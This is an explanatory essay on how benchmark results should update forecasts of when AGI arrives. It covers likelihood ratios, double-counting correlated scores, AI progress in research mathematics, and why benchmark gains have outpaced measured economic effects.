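Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI, under a stated definition, will exist by the end of 2030. If it will, AGI is "near", and otherwise it is "far". A company then announces that its model has passed an invented benchmark, the General Intelligence Test. The reader has to estimate how likely a pass this year was if AGI is near, and how likely it was if AGI is far. Dividing the "near" probability by the "far" one gives the *likelihood ratio*, and

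odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

A 40% chance that AGI is near means odds of 0.4/0.6. If the probability of a pass is 0.9 when AGI is near and 0.6 when it is far, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The new odds are (0.4/0.6) × 1.5 = 1, so the forecast rises to 50%.

The table compares this reader with two others who also start at 40%. One thinks targeted effort makes a pass likely either way. The other takes the test's name literally and thinks hardly anything short of AGI could pass.

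| Reader's view of the test | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance of a pass if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat informative | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 50% | 14% |
| Developers target it | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 43% | 18% |
| Name taken literally | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 86% | 7% |

The three readers nearly agree on how likely a model would be to pass the test if AGI is near. Their forecasts are 43 points apart because they disagree about how likely a model would be to pass even if AGI is not near, a question that an ambitious benchmark name makes easy to forget.

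These probabilities have to be estimated, and history gives some guidance. AI had beaten the human baselines on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE by early 2021, when AGI was still at least five years away. It is therefore hard to defend a probability of only 0.1 that AI would pass a popular benchmark while AGI is still far off. Small errors in the estimates matter much less. If the first reader had chosen 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.6, the forecast would have risen to 55% or 46%, respectively.

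### Expected and surprising results

The first reader's numbers also imply a forecast of the test result itself. The chance of a pass was

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72.

A pass was more likely than a fail, so it raises the AGI forecast by only 10 points, while a fail would have lowered it by 26. The two changes must cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, because a reader who expected the result to raise the forecast on average should have raised it already.

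Bayes' rule also sets an upper limit on the new forecast:

forecast after the result ≤ forecast before it ÷ probability of the result.

Someone who was 80% sure that a model would pass can raise their forecast to at most 0.4/0.8, or 50%, after it does. Someone who was 95% sure can reach only 42%. To end at 86%, the literal reader must have thought beforehand that the model had only a 42% chance of passing. Anyone who confidently expected the pass and then jumps to 86% has contradicted their earlier view.

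Writing down a forecast before a result comes out prevents people from believing afterwards that they saw it coming, or that nobody could have. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recommends doing this and reviews how a group of forecasters did in 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Someone who shared those forecasts had more reason to change their mind after seeing the revenue than after seeing the benchmark scores.

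A score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath surprised forecasters in 2026. After GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38%, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money prediction market, gave a 4% chance that the year's best score would reach 90%, and their median was a little under 70%. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the surprise came from Epoch AI's corrections to the test in June, which had raised scores. The market also limits how much an AI system may spend on each problem, and OpenAI's result may not meet that condition.

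A surprising result can justify a large change in a forecast, but it doesn't always. Suppose the reader with the 40% forecast had also put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%. If the reader arrived at that 4% by combining a 7% chance of such a score if AGI is near with a 2% chance if it is far, the forecast should rise to 70%. If the reader instead thought that research mathematics had nothing to do with the date of AGI, the chance was 4% in both cases and the forecast should stay at 40%, even though the score was just as surprising.

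### Counting the same evidence twice

Companies usually announce several scores at once. Suppose a model passes three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the results are independent, apart from their shared link to AGI's date, the reader can multiply the ratios:

0.67 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25,

which is a forecast of 69%. But if one cause, such as a larger training run, made the model pass all three, the other two passes add nothing once the reader knows about one of them. The forecast should then be 50%.

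Most real cases fall between these extremes. The update from each further pass depends on how likely that pass was, given the passes already known. If the likelihood ratios for the second and third tests shrink to 1.1 each, the forecast is 55%.

Benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across different subjects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, can therefore place results from many tests on a single scale of ability. The correlation could come from a general ability or from companies' separate work on each subject, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes.

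Multiplying the ratios would be a mistake in either case, since a company's decision to work on everything is also a shared cause. But the reason the scores rose together affects how far the whole set should move a forecast. A rise in general ability would be better evidence that AGI is near than a larger budget for training data in ten separate subjects.

Measures that look different can overlap too. Epoch reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon was highly correlated with Epoch's capabilities index until METR's tasks became too easy. Someone who raises a forecast because of the index and again because of the time horizon is mostly counting the same progress twice.

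The same problem can affect a comparison of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. It does, but by less than if the methods were fully independent, because the experts, traders and modellers have all seen many of the same test results.

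### "Only a benchmark"

A reader who has learned about targeted effort, contamination and misleading names may decide to ignore every passed test. In Bayes' rule, this means giving every pass a likelihood ratio of 1, so the forecast stays at 40% even after fifty passes.

Few people apply this rule consistently. Many who dismiss a pass as "only a benchmark" had earlier cited low scores on the same test as evidence that AGI was far away. These positions are incompatible, because if a fail was more likely with AGI far than with AGI near, then a pass was more likely with AGI near. In the table, every reader whose forecast falls after a fail must raise it at least slightly after a pass.

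Passing a test is also still evidence that a model can do the tasks in it. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues in the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that a model with a high score on GPQA Diamond really can answer self-contained science questions of that difficulty.

Sceptics can avoid dismissing every test result by stating in advance which results would change their forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments likewise decide what would make them reconsider their plans. They suggest that the assumptions behind later AGI dates would need revision if AI could complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

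People can still disagree about whether a result meets a trigger this specific. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch built with METR, a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Models have recreated a program of about 16,000 lines that converts documents into web pages. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, guesses that this would take an experienced engineer multiple weeks without AI, but calls the guess extremely speculative. The model has full documentation and a working copy of the program to check its output against, which few real projects provide. Someone who set the trigger of several weeks should have decided beforehand whether a task like this would meet it.

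Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is a good example of scepticism that new evidence could change. Its author considers benchmarks a poor guide to automation and instead tested AI agents on three real tasks from work at Epoch. In February none of the results was good enough to use. The author then estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of succeeding at each task: late 2027 for rebuilding a complicated interactive web page, mid-2028 for moving an article onto two websites, and around the end of 2028 for writing a publishable article from supplied data. The author put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% or less for each task. If AI succeeds much sooner than forecast, the author will have a clear reason to reconsider.

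### Whether mathematics scores gave fair warning

Mathematics is the best recent case for taking scores seriously. By late 2025 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Scores then rose on research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the set's 48 problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, and on a corrected version of the set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Astra 97.6%.

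Proofs of open problems soon followed. Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026, and in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked with Anthropic's Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

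A competition problem has a known solution that a gifted student can find in an afternoon, while an open problem can take up whole careers. Because of this difference, a sceptic in 2025 could reasonably have said that competition scores had little to do with work on open problems, but AI soon made progress on those too.

Leaked answers can't easily explain the rise on Tier 4 either. OpenAI had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference is not statistically significant, but leaked answers would have led to a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see.

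The scores were reasonable evidence that AI was approaching original mathematics, but not of when it would get there. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI would prove a famous conjecture within the year. By the summer, scores on Tier 4 were close to the maximum. If the chance of seeing such scores was 90% if a proof was coming that year and 30% if it wasn't, the forecast should have risen to 25%. That is high enough to justify preparing for a proof, but too low to expect one.

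The ratio in this example is 3, twice the 1.5 that the first reader used for AGI. Solving research-level problems is much closer to proving theorems than to the whole range of human work, so the same score can be strong evidence about mathematics but weak evidence about AGI.

One success doesn't show that high scores are usually followed by the larger achievement. Mathematics is an obvious example now because AI systems went on to produce proofs. After the January 2018 headlines about AI reading, systems still couldn't read product reviews as well as people, and Burnham counts Deep Blue's chess victory as a false sign that AGI was coming. Mathematical answers are also easier to check than the results of most work, so AI's record in mathematics is a better guide to how it will do in programming than in management or teaching.

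Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The answer depends on what a person expected beforehand. Someone who thought AI would master most office work before it could settle a question like this has good reason to move their AGI forecast a long way, while someone who expected mathematics to be among the first fields AI mastered should move it less.

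### When scores outrun economic effects

The strongest reason for caution about high scores is that AI's economic effects have been smaller than people expected. Adamczewski says that if someone had described GPQA's questions to him in 2020 and said AI would solve them, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than had appeared by the time models scored 50%. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, led to a similar disappointment. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it by February 2026, but Epoch still described AI's economic effects as muted.

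One of several explanations from Epoch's staff is that testers choose tidy tasks with clear endings so they can run a benchmark quickly and often. This fits GDPval only partly, since people grade its results. Burnham puts more weight on GDPval's tasks being self-contained. The model receives the documents it needs and usually produces one document in return, whereas an employee has to find out what is wanted, who has the information and what went wrong last time.

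Burnham also cites a comparison with programming by a colleague, Florian Brand. AI that could fix bugs and add small features changed how programmers spend their days without replacing them, and AI that succeeds on GDPval might do the same for other office workers. When AI takes over part of a job, people spend more time on the rest. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to think of good follow-up questions during the recording.

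*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* quotes Epoch's explanation that language model researchers in 2016 rarely thought of their models as capable of useful work, so they may have deliberately designed cheap, simple substitutes for real tasks. AI then improved faster than they had expected, and scores on the substitutes neared the maximum while the real tasks remained unsolved.

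If messy real work only lowers AI's performance by a fixed proportion, economic effects should arrive late but then grow as fast as the scores. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls this proportion a "messiness tax" and says it could plausibly be constant. Epoch cites some evidence for this from tasks in which AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR's time horizons for these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures but doubled at about the same rate, roughly twice a year. At that rate, a gap of this size would delay a date based on the headline trend by about three years.

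Current economic data are mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks twelve indicators of economic transformation and, as of May, found no evidence of it in seven. Epoch's polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets, though both companies have an interest in good news about AI and work. AI companies' revenue, however, grew faster than forecasters expected in 2025. Burnham counts that revenue and the enormous investment in AI as a real effect that the scores had foreshadowed.

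Muted effects are also evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to them as it does to a test result. They are likely if AGI is far, but also fairly likely if it is near, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the likelihood ratio for near AGI is 0.75, and a reader who was at 50% after the General Intelligence Test would drop to 43%.

A test made of paid work gives more direct evidence than exam questions or national statistics. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects are worth more than $140,000 in total and took people over 6,000 hours, an average of nearly $600 and 25 hours each. Human graders compare each AI result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept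 the AI's work.

When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Chance can't explain a rise of that size, but some of it may have come from a better harness, in which a second agent criticises the work until it approves the result, and from a budget of up to $150 a project. Fable 5 is no longer the newest model, so the best current score may be higher.

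The index shows why measuring real work is slow and expensive. The center built an automated judge to replace the human graders, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while the human graders gave the model 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the client needed was crude and misshapen. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file would miss those flaws. The projects that took people longest were no harder for AI than the shorter ones, so forecasters can't use METR's time horizons to predict which freelance work AI will take over next.

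At 15.8%, AI still fails on about five projects in six, which is a good reason to doubt that it can already do most remote work. But the score is rising fast enough that this may change before long. The index gained about 2 points on the log-odds scale in less than a year, and another gain of that size would bring it to 58%. If it reaches 58% by the end of 2027, a reader who expected that should hardly change their AGI forecast, but one who expected 25% should be ready to change it a good deal.
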